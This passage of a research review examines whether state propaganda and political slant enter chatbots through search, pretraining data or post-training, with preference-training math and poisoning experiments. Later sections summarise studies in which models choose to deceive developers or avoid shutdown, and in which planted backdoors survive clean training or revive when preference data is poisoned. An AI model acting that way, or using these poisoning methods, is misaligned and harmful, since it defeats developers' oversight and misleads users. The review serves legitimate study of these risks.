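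Search can also shift a chatbot's answer without any change to the model's weights, so a false answer from a chatbot with search is not evidence that disinformation was planted in its training data. In an experiment on territorial disputes, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gave models articles from a country's state media to use as sources. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most of all when the articles were in English and therefore aimed at foreigners.

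Chatbots do not cite everything they read, so an answer without a link may still have come from search. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, studied about 14,000 real conversations and found that models often fail to cite relevant pages they have read. GDI had the same problem with Claude, which searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. So the 17 false answers without a Pravda link in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues could have come from uncited pages, the weights, or guessing.

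Demos also never checked whether the foundation's articles reached the models through search or through training, a fair criticism made in flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *Haversack of RAG*. The post adds that a page setting Demos treated as a sign of deliberate targeting also appears on Demos's own website. Maristany de las Casas is more cautious, writing that limited data access makes it impossible to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

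Training data probably does affect these results, but partly by making chatbots more accurate. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. A chatbot that debunks a well-known story may therefore have learned both the story and its refutation.

### Tests that would separate weights from search

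The simplest test is to ask the same questions with search switched off. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes how the Estonian Language Institute did this with 60 models in June 2026. The test used 75 questions in three languages, covering 14 Russian narratives, and each answer was scored from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Another Claude model did the scoring, which may have biased the results, although disinformation experts had validated it. Switching off search doesn't remove the effects of post-training, so a good score may mean that the developer taught the model to reject propaganda rather than that its training data contained little of it.

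Answers without search can also vary with the prompt. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), Kamińska and Klynina asked Google's Gemma 3 and three models built on it to divide 100% between two positions on each of ten disputes, such as whether Ukrainians are a nation distinct from Russians. On that question, in Russian, Gemma gave the "distinct nation" position 75% after a conversational prompt but 35% after a prompt asking for a structured analysis, even though the analysis concluded that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger. The weights were the same both times, so one prompt can't establish what a model has learned. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) found that models that look neutral on standard factual measures still had stable leanings on the war, so factual questions can miss slant too.

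A test of Pravda without search would also need a control. Chatbots sometimes accept a false premise because the user supplied it, so researchers could include unpublished false stories of their own. If a model accepted these as often as Pravda's stories, planted text would not explain the result.

Base models avoid the problem of post-training, but researchers can get them only for some open-weight families and not for the main commercial chatbots. Text-completion tests work on both base models and chatbots, but the results are harder to interpret for Pravda. The network copies other outlets, so a model that completes one of its articles may have learned the text from the original. Phrases that exist only on Pravda sites, such as the network's translation mistakes, would be better test material.

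To measure an effect on answers, researchers could compare models trained before and after the campaign. A newer model differs from an older one in many ways, so the comparison needs a second set of claims:

effect = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀)

Here a is how often a model with search off gives the false answer on claims that Pravda spread, and b is the same rate for similar false claims that Pravda did not spread. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the older and newer model. Hypothetically, if a rose from 4% to 9% while b rose from 4% to 7%, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. In practice, it would be hard to find claims that Pravda spread and other pro-Kremlin outlets did not. A cleaner experiment would train one open model twice, with and without the network's articles, much as Waight and colleagues did with scripted Chinese news.

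No published study appears to have done any of this for Pravda with a model recent enough to have trained on most of the network's articles. DFRLab came closest with its completion tests on a base model, but that model predates most of the network's output. Text completion, at least, is technically feasible on newer models, since Waight and colleagues have already used it on commercial models current in 2026 to look for Chinese official phrases. It is still unknown whether the Pravda network has changed any chatbot's weights, and neither NewsGuard's 33% nor the low rates in recent audits settle the question.

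## What ordinary fine-tuning does to planted content

Planted text may change a base model's weights, but the public uses the assistant that developers make from that model through post-training. If post-training also corrected false claims, developers would not have to look for them. The mathematics of preference training gives a reason to doubt that it does, and experiments have had mixed results. Planted beliefs were still present after post-training in one experiment and almost gone in another.

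### Why preference training can leave a claim alone

Post-training starts with SFT, which uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it to example answers. If none of the examples is about biological laboratories in Ukraine, SFT teaches the model nothing directly about that subject. The same is true of preference training, where the consequence can be derived from a formula.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward function r that scores the preferred answers higher. The developer then looks for a model π that maximises the objective set out by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

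E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood after SFT:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers include this penalty because the reward function is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw, and because a model trained without it may repeat one high-scoring answer. DPO optimizes the same objective without a separate reward function.

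If training reached the optimum exactly, the probability of each answer would be

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that question add up to 1. Dividing this expression for one answer by the same expression for another cancels Z(x). What remains is a formula for the odds between them, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*:

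new odds = reference odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

If both answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change, whatever the value of β. So if raters never compare a planted claim with the truth, and nothing else gives either answer a higher reward, preference training doesn't change how likely the model is to state the claim.

Suppose that after SFT the odds are 3:1 for a false claim, so the model gives it in 75% of the answers that take a side. The developer wants odds of 1:19, or 5%. The odds have to fall by a factor of 3 × 19 = 57, which requires the true answer to earn more reward by

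β · ln 57 ≈ 4.04β

This gap is small, about 0.40 if β is 0.1. Developers usually convert comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers an answer with reward r₁ to one with reward r₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). A gap of 0.40 means that raters choose the true answer only about 60% of the time. Preference training could easily correct the claim if raters compared it with the truth, but they probably never make that comparison for an obscure planted claim.

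Even a question on the right subject may not produce a useful comparison, because developers often have the model write both answers, and both may repeat the false claim. If the model favored one answer 3 to 1, 37.5% of the pairs (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) would contain one true and one false answer. If it gave the false claim 99% of the time, only about 2% would. The most firmly planted claims therefore get the least correction. The rater also has to know which answer is true, and the rater is sometimes another language model that may have been trained on the same web pages.

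### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that training can set the probabilities for each question separately. In a real model the same weights affect many subjects, so comparisons about medicine or history can change an answer about Ukraine. This could help with a goal that Rafailov and colleagues describe, which is for a model to learn about a misconception that half of all people believe without repeating it in half of its answers. If raters consistently reward accuracy, a model might learn to favor what reliable sources state, even on subjects that no rater saw. However, raters who like confident answers might raise the odds of a confidently stated falsehood.

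Rewards are also rarely equal. A fitted reward function gives slightly different scores to any two answers, if only because of their style, and β determines how much these differences change the odds between them. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, an accidental gap of 0.004 changes the odds by a factor of 57, so 3:1 could become 1:19 or 171:1, depending on which answer scores higher. Exact ties are normal only when the reward marks an answer right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming.

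Real training also doesn't reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that with right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, training tends to concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers instead of keeping their original proportions. If the reward accepted both a planted claim and the truth, the model could end up giving only one of them, possibly the planted one.

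Finally, the reference model has already been through SFT. The standard SFT loss doesn't penalize moving away from the base model, so SFT may already have changed the odds a great deal. The formula explains why a planted belief could survive, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### The first direct test

Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiment that planted text in pretraining data and tracked its effects through to a finished chatbot. They used the published code for OLMo, an earlier version of the Allen Institute's models, to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens (about 5% of the full OLMo dataset). They then applied SFT and DPO, using one public collection of conversations for helpfulness and another for safety. They tested four attacks in separate models, each at a poison rate of 0.1%.

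| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Revealing the prompt | Yes | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in harmful answers |
| Favouring one side of a comparison | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

The last row shows results for planted beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 comparisons. Half were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half had a factually correct answer, and the researchers always planted the wrong one, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, they planted answers to 40 questions and kept 10 others for testing. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative.

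The odds formula predicts the survival of these beliefs, since general conversations seldom compare Mont Blanc with Everest. It also fits the one failure, because safety training rewards refusing harmful requests, which is the behaviour the backdoor was meant to switch off. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack may have failed because their models were too weak to learn it properly. With the trigger present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text where a clean model gave a safe answer, so safety training had not removed every effect of the planted text.

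Zhang and colleagues considered a 0.1% poisoning rate practical because an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of OLMo's data. That attack would poison up to 0.27% of the corpus. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, however, Wikipedia supplies only 0.04% of the tokens, so the same attack would poison about 0.003%. They tested rates below 0.1% only for the gibberish backdoor, which survived at 0.001%, so their experiment doesn't show whether a planted belief would survive at such low rates.

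### A later test with the opposite trend

In their July 2026 experiment on preferences between companies, Graf and colleagues planted one of three product comparisons from Zhang and colleagues (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna) in each model. They used five model sizes and poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. They then post-trained the models using SFT on the safety and chat parts of Olmo 3's data, without preference training.

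The researchers also varied the format of the planted passages. Some looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, some used the labels "Q" and "A", and some gave a question and its answer in ordinary prose without labels. The table shows how much more often poisoned models favoured the planted company than clean models did at the 0.1% rate, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Conversation, before SFT | Conversation, after SFT | "Q" and "A", after SFT | No labels, after SFT |
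|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Before SFT, the planted text had about the same effect at every model size. After SFT, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect of the planted conversations, and the largest kept about 14%. The passages without labels, which look most like ordinary web text, had almost no effect left in the two largest models.

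The amount of planted text hardly mattered after SFT. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shift was 2.3 points at the lowest poison rate and 2.6 at the highest, which used a hundred times more planted text. These shifts may be partly noise, because Graf and colleagues tested each comparison on 20 held-out prompts, and the scores of clean models after SFT varied by five points between model sizes.

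At the lowest rate, the shift left after SFT was at least as large in the largest model as in the smallest, which had 1.8 points left. The largest model had learned more from the planted text and then lost more of what it learned. Larger models may therefore be better both at picking up a planted preference and at dropping it during SFT.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, so a reliable shift of two or three points would qualify. But they describe a consistent bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, whereas the effect in Graf and colleagues' results trends towards zero at about one billion.

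Model size can't explain this, because the two sets of models overlap between 604 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The number of training stages can't explain it either, because the beliefs that survived had gone through DPO as well as SFT. Graf and colleagues also didn't plant too little. At the 0.1% rate, their largest model trained on 52 million planted tokens about a single pair of companies, while Zhang and colleagues divided 100 million planted tokens among 100 comparisons, or about a million each if they divided them evenly.

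Repetition is a more promising explanation. Those 52 million tokens came from only 40 short passages. At roughly 50 tokens per passage, each appeared about 26,000 times in training. Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 different questions, so by the same rough calculation each appeared about 500 times, in several conversation layouts. A model that has memorised 40 passages may have learned something narrow that SFT easily disrupts. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents work better than paraphrases when a claim matters only indirectly, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

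Graf and colleagues also post-trained their models differently, using newer SFT data and going through it twice with the same settings for every model size, which may have disturbed the larger models more. All three of their comparisons concern opinions about companies, while half of Zhang and colleagues' were factual errors. Applying each team's post-training to the other's poisoned models would show whether the data or the later training caused the different results.

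### Larger models and broader leanings

A third experiment planted a general tendency instead of isolated claims. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of selected material. For some models, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well or badly, which made up about 1% of the training data. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

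The base model without added documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, with about two million supervised fine-tuning conversations and 270,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimization. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents.

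The model trained on the bad examples had the opposite result and ended up choosing harmful actions less often than the model without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to unwanted behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They also report that other ways of adding the bad examples left a lasting increase in harmful choices, so post-training can't be relied on to reverse such a tendency.

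The results of Tice and colleagues support the idea that the subject of the post-training data matters. Their well-behaved model became slightly worse during post-training. They attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, and the planted documents, which concerned deception and the pursuit of power. So a large amount of safety training can do little for a behaviour its examples do not cover.

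Political slant can also last through SFT. It did in the Llama models that Waight and colleagues trained on scripted Chinese news, though that experiment included no preference training.

These studies don't establish what would happen in a frontier model. Llama 3.1 405B has about 300 times as many parameters as Graf and colleagues' largest model and nearly 60 times as many as Zhang and colleagues'. If planted beliefs continued to fade more in larger models, a frontier model would probably keep little of a narrow commercial preference. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and the persistence of beliefs, and Tice and colleagues planted far more text than any known campaign could. Commercial post-training is also much more extensive than the fine-tuning in these studies, but it helps remove planted content only to the extent that it covers the same subject or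 teaches a general habit of accuracy that carries over to that subject.

### Backdoors after clean training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) popularised the idea that safety training might fail to remove planted behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues inserted backdoors by fine-tuning, then trained the models on clean safety data. As Zhang and colleagues recount, the safety training did not remove the backdoors. But the experiment assumed an attacker who could fine-tune the model on a large amount of malicious data, which someone publishing web pages can't do.

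Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put the malicious text in the pretraining data instead. They trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, with a backdoor meant to cause a harmful action when a trigger appeared. The poison rate was 0.1%, and all later training (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results) was clean. The researchers gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent took the harmful action at least once. With the more effective of two trigger types, the attack succeeded on 13% of requests at 600 million parameters and 93% at 4 billion. With the other type, success rose from 2% to 10.5%.

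The 4-billion-parameter agent took the harmful action in response to the stronger trigger 92.0% of the time after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The odds formula plausibly explains why the rate barely changed, since clean training data contains no comparison between the harmful action and a safe one when the trigger is present. The agents almost never took the action without a trigger, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

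Hu and colleagues also found that documents stating the planted rule in ordinary prose usually worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. Graf and colleagues found no advantage for prose after SFT, and in their largest models prose did worse. The most likely reason for the difference is again variety, since Hu and colleagues wrote their documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily replaces a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct something the model has learned as a fact. If that also applies to planted beliefs, the effects of propaganda articles could last longer than those of Graf and colleagues' short passages.

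Evidence from backdoors can't settle this, because so little other text competes with the triggers. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they haven't tested any. They also leave open whether behaviour more complex than reproducing a fixed text would last as well, and political slant is more complex than that.

### When the post-training data is poisoned too

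All these experiments used clean post-training data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned data on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first poisoned the SFT data with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Altering 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for the backdoor to work more than 90% of the time.

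Clean preference training then reduced its success almost to zero, whether by DPO or by reinforcement learning with a reward function. Like the safety data in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, these preference pairs dealt with harmful requests, so the training addressed the behaviour directly even though the trigger was absent.

When the researchers also poisoned the preference data, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appeared, the backdoor returned. The DPO results are weak evidence that it had been dormant, because poisoned DPO data could create a strong backdoor on its own. Changing 1.5% of the pairs gave a success rate of 93% in the smallest model. The reinforcement learning results are more convincing, because neither poisoned SFT data nor a poisoned reward function had much effect alone, but in the larger models the two together produced a working backdoor.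 Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it. Such a model passes the first standard of removal, because it has stopped misbehaving, but fails the second if a little more training can bring the behaviour back.

A poisoned SFT stage can also make the KL penalty help preserve planted behaviour, because the penalty keeps the model close to a reference that contains it. An extra round of clean DPO before the reinforcement learning largely prevented the SFT backdoor from returning, which suggests that clean training on the right subject still helps even if it does not remove everything.

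Sanderson and colleagues tested only backdoors, but dishonest ratings could affect planted beliefs in the same way. If a dataset contains only a handful of comparisons about an obscure claim, a few false ratings could give the planted answer the higher reward. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers avoids this risk because it uses no outside ratings. But it does little to correct political claims, because a program can't check an account of who is responsible for a war.

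## Whether political slant comes from the training text or from post-training

If a model favors a party or a government, the right correction depends on where the slant came from. It may have come from web text, in which case outsiders could have contributed to it, and post-training has to counteract what the model already learned. Or the developer may have introduced it, perhaps by accident, through the example answers and ratings used in post-training. Researchers have evidence for both explanations, but much of the evidence for each concerns a different kind of slant.

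### Partisan text in training data

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how training text affects political slant by continuing the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three collections came from news outlets and three from Reddit, and each group of three had a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centrist or non-political collection. The researchers then scored the models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements with an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10.

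Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where lower scores are more liberal. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Adding more text and repeating it more often did not push the model towards the ends of the scale.

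The slant also affected misinformation detection. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa for this task, the left-leaning ones were stricter with falsehoods from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning outlets, while the right-leaning ones did the reverse. This is good evidence that text can cause slant, but the partisan text came at the end of pretraining, and neither model was then post-trained into an assistant.

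For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.4 million English documents from the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families whose data hardly overlap. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and when they disagreed, one model's label took precedence.

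| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3's SFT data | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
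| Olmo 3's DPO data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The true imbalance is probably larger, because the classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a set of news articles labelled by people, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones. The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. The count for the DPO data is hard to interpret, because a left-leaning pair of answers teaches a model little about politics if both take the same position.

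Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' own positions. They used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, grouped into eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, they scored a training set as

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. They scored the models' answers on a similar scale. The correlation between data and model averaged 0.88. It was highest for Olmo's SFT data and the model trained on it, at 0.96, and lowest for Pythia, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

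These correlations are high, but each is calculated from only eight points, and they are weak evidence about which stage matters. The positions in the four pretraining sets also correlate with each other, at an average of 0.96, so one family's data would probably predict another family's positions almost as well. Olmo's base model is more useful evidence because it already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, though more weakly and less consistently. That would be surprising if post-training had created the whole slant. Ceron and colleagues treat the result as an association rather than proof that the data caused the models' positions.

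### Base and chat models from seven labs

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing seven base models with the chat models made from them through post-training. Three of the pairs came from Western companies (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries and filled in the names from 28 country pairs. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters a country's airspace and the country shoots it down. One side says the entry was a navigation error and the other says it was deliberate. The model answers A or B to choose which country acted more justifiably. Each type of scenario had a version with the roles reversed, and the researchers averaged over both orders of the country names so that a tendency to choose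 A would cancel out.

They also asked which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. If it names the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. For the main analysis, they therefore kept only the 31 scenarios in which the answer switched between the two questions in at least 70% of model-language combinations. A looser filter that kept 75 scenarios gave results in the same direction.

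Bladon and Bent report the results in log-odds:

L = log P(China) − log P(other country)

The odds of choosing China are e^L. A score of 0 means even odds, +1 means about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the reverse. In English, the four Chinese models scored as follows:

| Model | Base log-odds | Chat log-odds | Base odds | Chat odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 to 1 | 18.4 to 1 |
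| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 to 1 | 1.19 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 to 1 | 0.49 to 1 |

Qwen went from choosing China slightly less than half the time to choosing it about 95% of the time. The abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 was the model's final odds, which were about 21 times its starting odds. The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04 log-odds. If that counts as moving toward their makers' side, the models from all the labs but Yi, six of the seven, shifted in the expected direction.

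That pattern could be chance. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also takes the size of the shifts into account gives p = 0.032. One of the six is doubtful, because Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu's base model, which behaves very differently from the others, had already seen instruction data. Without it the count is five out of six, and the coin-toss p-value rises to about 0.22.

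"The maker's side" is also a loose description of the Western models' slant. The chat model from Mistral, a French company, was biased against France when asked in English and favoured it only when asked in French. All three Western models were harder on China when the opponent was a country such as Indonesia than when it was the United States. That doesn't look much like loyalty to the West, and might reflect a general preference for the less powerful side.

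The result for Qwen is much stronger than the pattern across labs. It held up when the researchers reworded the question, and telling Qwen to be neutral weakened it but didn't remove it. But its size depends on the test. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its score fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1, and it chose China about as often as the other country, partly because it tended to choose option B whatever that option was.

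### What a neutral base model means

The claim that bias starts in post-training depends on the base models being neutral, and six of the seven scored fairly close to zero. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a bias that this test can't detect. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes the same problem with the Political Compass, where a model ends up near the centre if its answers don't depend on the content of the questions. A base model would also look neutral here if its answers depended little on which country was which. Mistral's base model hardly answered the question, giving A and B a combined probability of 0.0004.

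The researchers' own figures suggest that the training text has some influence. All seven base models were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 log-odds. The average shift was about 0.32, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. The chat models shifted by an average of 0.52, but less consistently, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). So at least some of the language gap seems to exist before post-training. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that chatbots are more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese. However, the shifts are small, and using a language model to translate the scenarios may have affected them.

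The test's scenarios had to work for any two countries, so they also leave out subjects such as Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, on which state media probably have the most influence. All the models tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### How post-training changes political stances

There is better evidence that post-training *can* determine a model's politics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular SFT datasets, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) and Alpaca (machine-written instructions and answers). They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

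The choice of dataset changed the models' stances on political topics, often very early in training. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The shifts match the stances in the datasets. On these topics, 72% of the WildChat examples sampled were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they could easily give a model a political stance without meaning to.

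Preference training on two standard datasets changed these stances very little. The preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in style, so training did little to favour either position, as the odds formula predicts. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers took different positions, DPO changed the stances considerably.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took US survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and made eleven training sets ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. SFT on these sets could make the same Llama base model agree almost completely with either party. On the questions covered in training, the models' answers were more one-sided than the training data. On other questions, they shifted in the same direction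 but less strongly.

### The argument that aligned models must lean left

If post-training causes the slant, its goals may explain why models lean left. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers cannot train a model to be harmless and honest without also making it lean left. Training for harmlessness teaches a model to avoid hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of progressive ethics. Conservative ethics gives more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers do not train for. Training for honesty teaches a model to follow expert consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff concludes that treating the left lean as a defect undermines alignment.

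Some evidence supports the part about honesty. Reward models score answers during preference training. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the little political content they found in the data. They had the models score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

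But the results vary by topic in a way that Hagendorff's argument does not explain. The left lean was strongest on labour unions, where people disagree mostly about values and interests rather than settled science. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the source of the bias, but suggest that the models may have learned some of these associations in pretraining. If so, the effect of training a model for honesty depends partly on the web text it learned from earlier.

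The lean also depends on how researchers measure it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models agreed with the Swiss left on general principles but were closer to the centre-right on actual ballot proposals, possibly because they tend to reject proposals with stated costs. Ceron and colleagues also took their statements from voting advice websites, so the models they tested might look less left-wing on real legislation. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved strongly to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. Part of the lean may therefore come from tailoring answers to the expected audience rather than from avoiding harm.

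Hagendorff concedes that many studies of political bias use poor methods, and that a developer could train for conservative values instead. The second concession considerably weakens the claim that a left-leaning slant is "inevitable", leaving a plausible claim about the goals most Western developers have chosen. The argument also covers only left and right. Training models to avoid harm cannot explain why Qwen sides with China and Llama does not.

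### How both explanations can be true

The formula for preference training gives a way to combine the two positions. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log(new odds) = log(reference odds) + (r₁ − r₂) / β

The first term partly reflects the web text, and the second is the change from preference training. For Qwen, the equivalent sum is −0.15 + 3.06 = +2.91, although the 3.06 covers all of Alibaba's post-training, including SFT. Bladon and Bent measured a large second term. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment with standard preference data, the second term was close to zero, so the earlier stages determined the sum.

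The two sources of slant are not fully independent. A reward model starts out as a language model and brings associations from pretraining with it, so pretraining text can influence the ratings that are supposed to correct it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from either Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions preferred words about achievement, and the Gemma versions preferred words about relationships. In an earlier pair of reward models from a single developer, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" when asked for the greatest thing ever, while the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love".

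One of Bladon and Bent's checks suggests how pretraining and post-training work together. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen most favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and least favoured the English-sounding "Bretherland". Alibaba's post-training examples almost certainly never mentioned Zhaodong. Qwen probably learned in pretraining that such names sound Chinese, and learned in post-training to favour whatever seems Chinese. If so, the pretraining data supplies the associations and post-training determines which of them affect the answers. Post-training can also hide an association without removing it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found that a chat model that gave balanced answers still contained partisan structure from its base model.

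Agreement between Chinese and Western models doesn't settle the matter either. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* treats their agreement in German as evidence against pretraining data as the cause. But pretraining data would also produce similar answers if different developers' web data contains much the same politics, as Ceron and colleagues found for English.

### An experiment that could separate the two

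To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary both. They could pretrain a model on two versions of a corpus that differ only in their political text, then give each base model two different kinds of post-training. Let y₀₀ be the slant of the model with neutral text and neutral post-training, y₁₀ the slant with slanted text only, y₀₁ with slanted post-training only, and y₁₁ with both. Then

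effect of text = ½ [(y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₀₁)]
effect of post-training = ½ [(y₀₁ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₁₀)]

If y₁₀ is close to y₀₀, neutral post-training has suppressed the slant from the text. The researchers would also need to repeat the runs and include topics that the post-training data does not cover.

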